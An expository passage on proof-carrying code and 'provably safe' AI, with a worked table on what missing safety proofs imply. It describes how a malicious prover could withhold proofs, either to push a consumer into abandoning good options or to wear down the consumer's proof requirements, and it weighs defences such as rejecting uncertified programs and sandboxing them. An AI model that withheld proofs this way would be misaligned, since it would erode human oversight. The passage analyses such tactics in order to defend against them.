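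Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a system can't be proven safe, there is a way for it to cause harm, but this applies only when no proof exists. In principle, a proof that a computer is safe could check every possible state. But a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. If there is no shorter proof, the consumer will never receive one, even if the computer is safe.

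Suppose a consumer receives 1,000 programs, of which 900 are safe and 100 are not. A sound checker accepts no certificates for the unsafe ones. The table compares an honest prover that can certify 80% of the safe programs with one that can certify 99%:

| Safe programs certified | Safe programs without a certificate | Unsafe programs without a certificate | Chance that an uncertified program is unsafe |
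|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 891 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

If the prover is honest, a missing proof becomes stronger evidence of a problem as the prover improves. This inference fails if the prover chooses which proofs to withhold. It might withhold a proof to make the consumer give up a good option. It might also withhold proofs for so many harmless programs that the consumer tires of rejecting them and relaxes the proof requirement.

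The consumer can ask other provers for a proof, since a certificate's validity doesn't depend on who supplies it. The consumer can also ask for a counterexample that would show the claim is false, such as an input that makes the program crash. Without a proof or a counterexample, the consumer still doesn't know whether the claim is true.

Rejecting every uncertified program keeps out all 100 unsafe ones, even if the prover is malicious. It also rejects 180 safe programs with the weaker prover but only 9 with the stronger one, so this loss shrinks as honest provers improve. If the consumer accepts uncertified programs as well, the certificates provide no protection, because a malicious prover can leave them out. A compromise is to run uncertified programs in a sandbox or with added safety checks, as operating systems did with packet filters before proof-carrying code. This makes the programs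 slower but still usable.

Rejecting outputs that lack a valid proof is safe only when the consumer can do without them. A company can usually keep using its old software for another week, but a doctor who rejects an uncertified treatment plan still has a patient to treat. If no other treatment is available, a prover can do harm just by withholding the proof.
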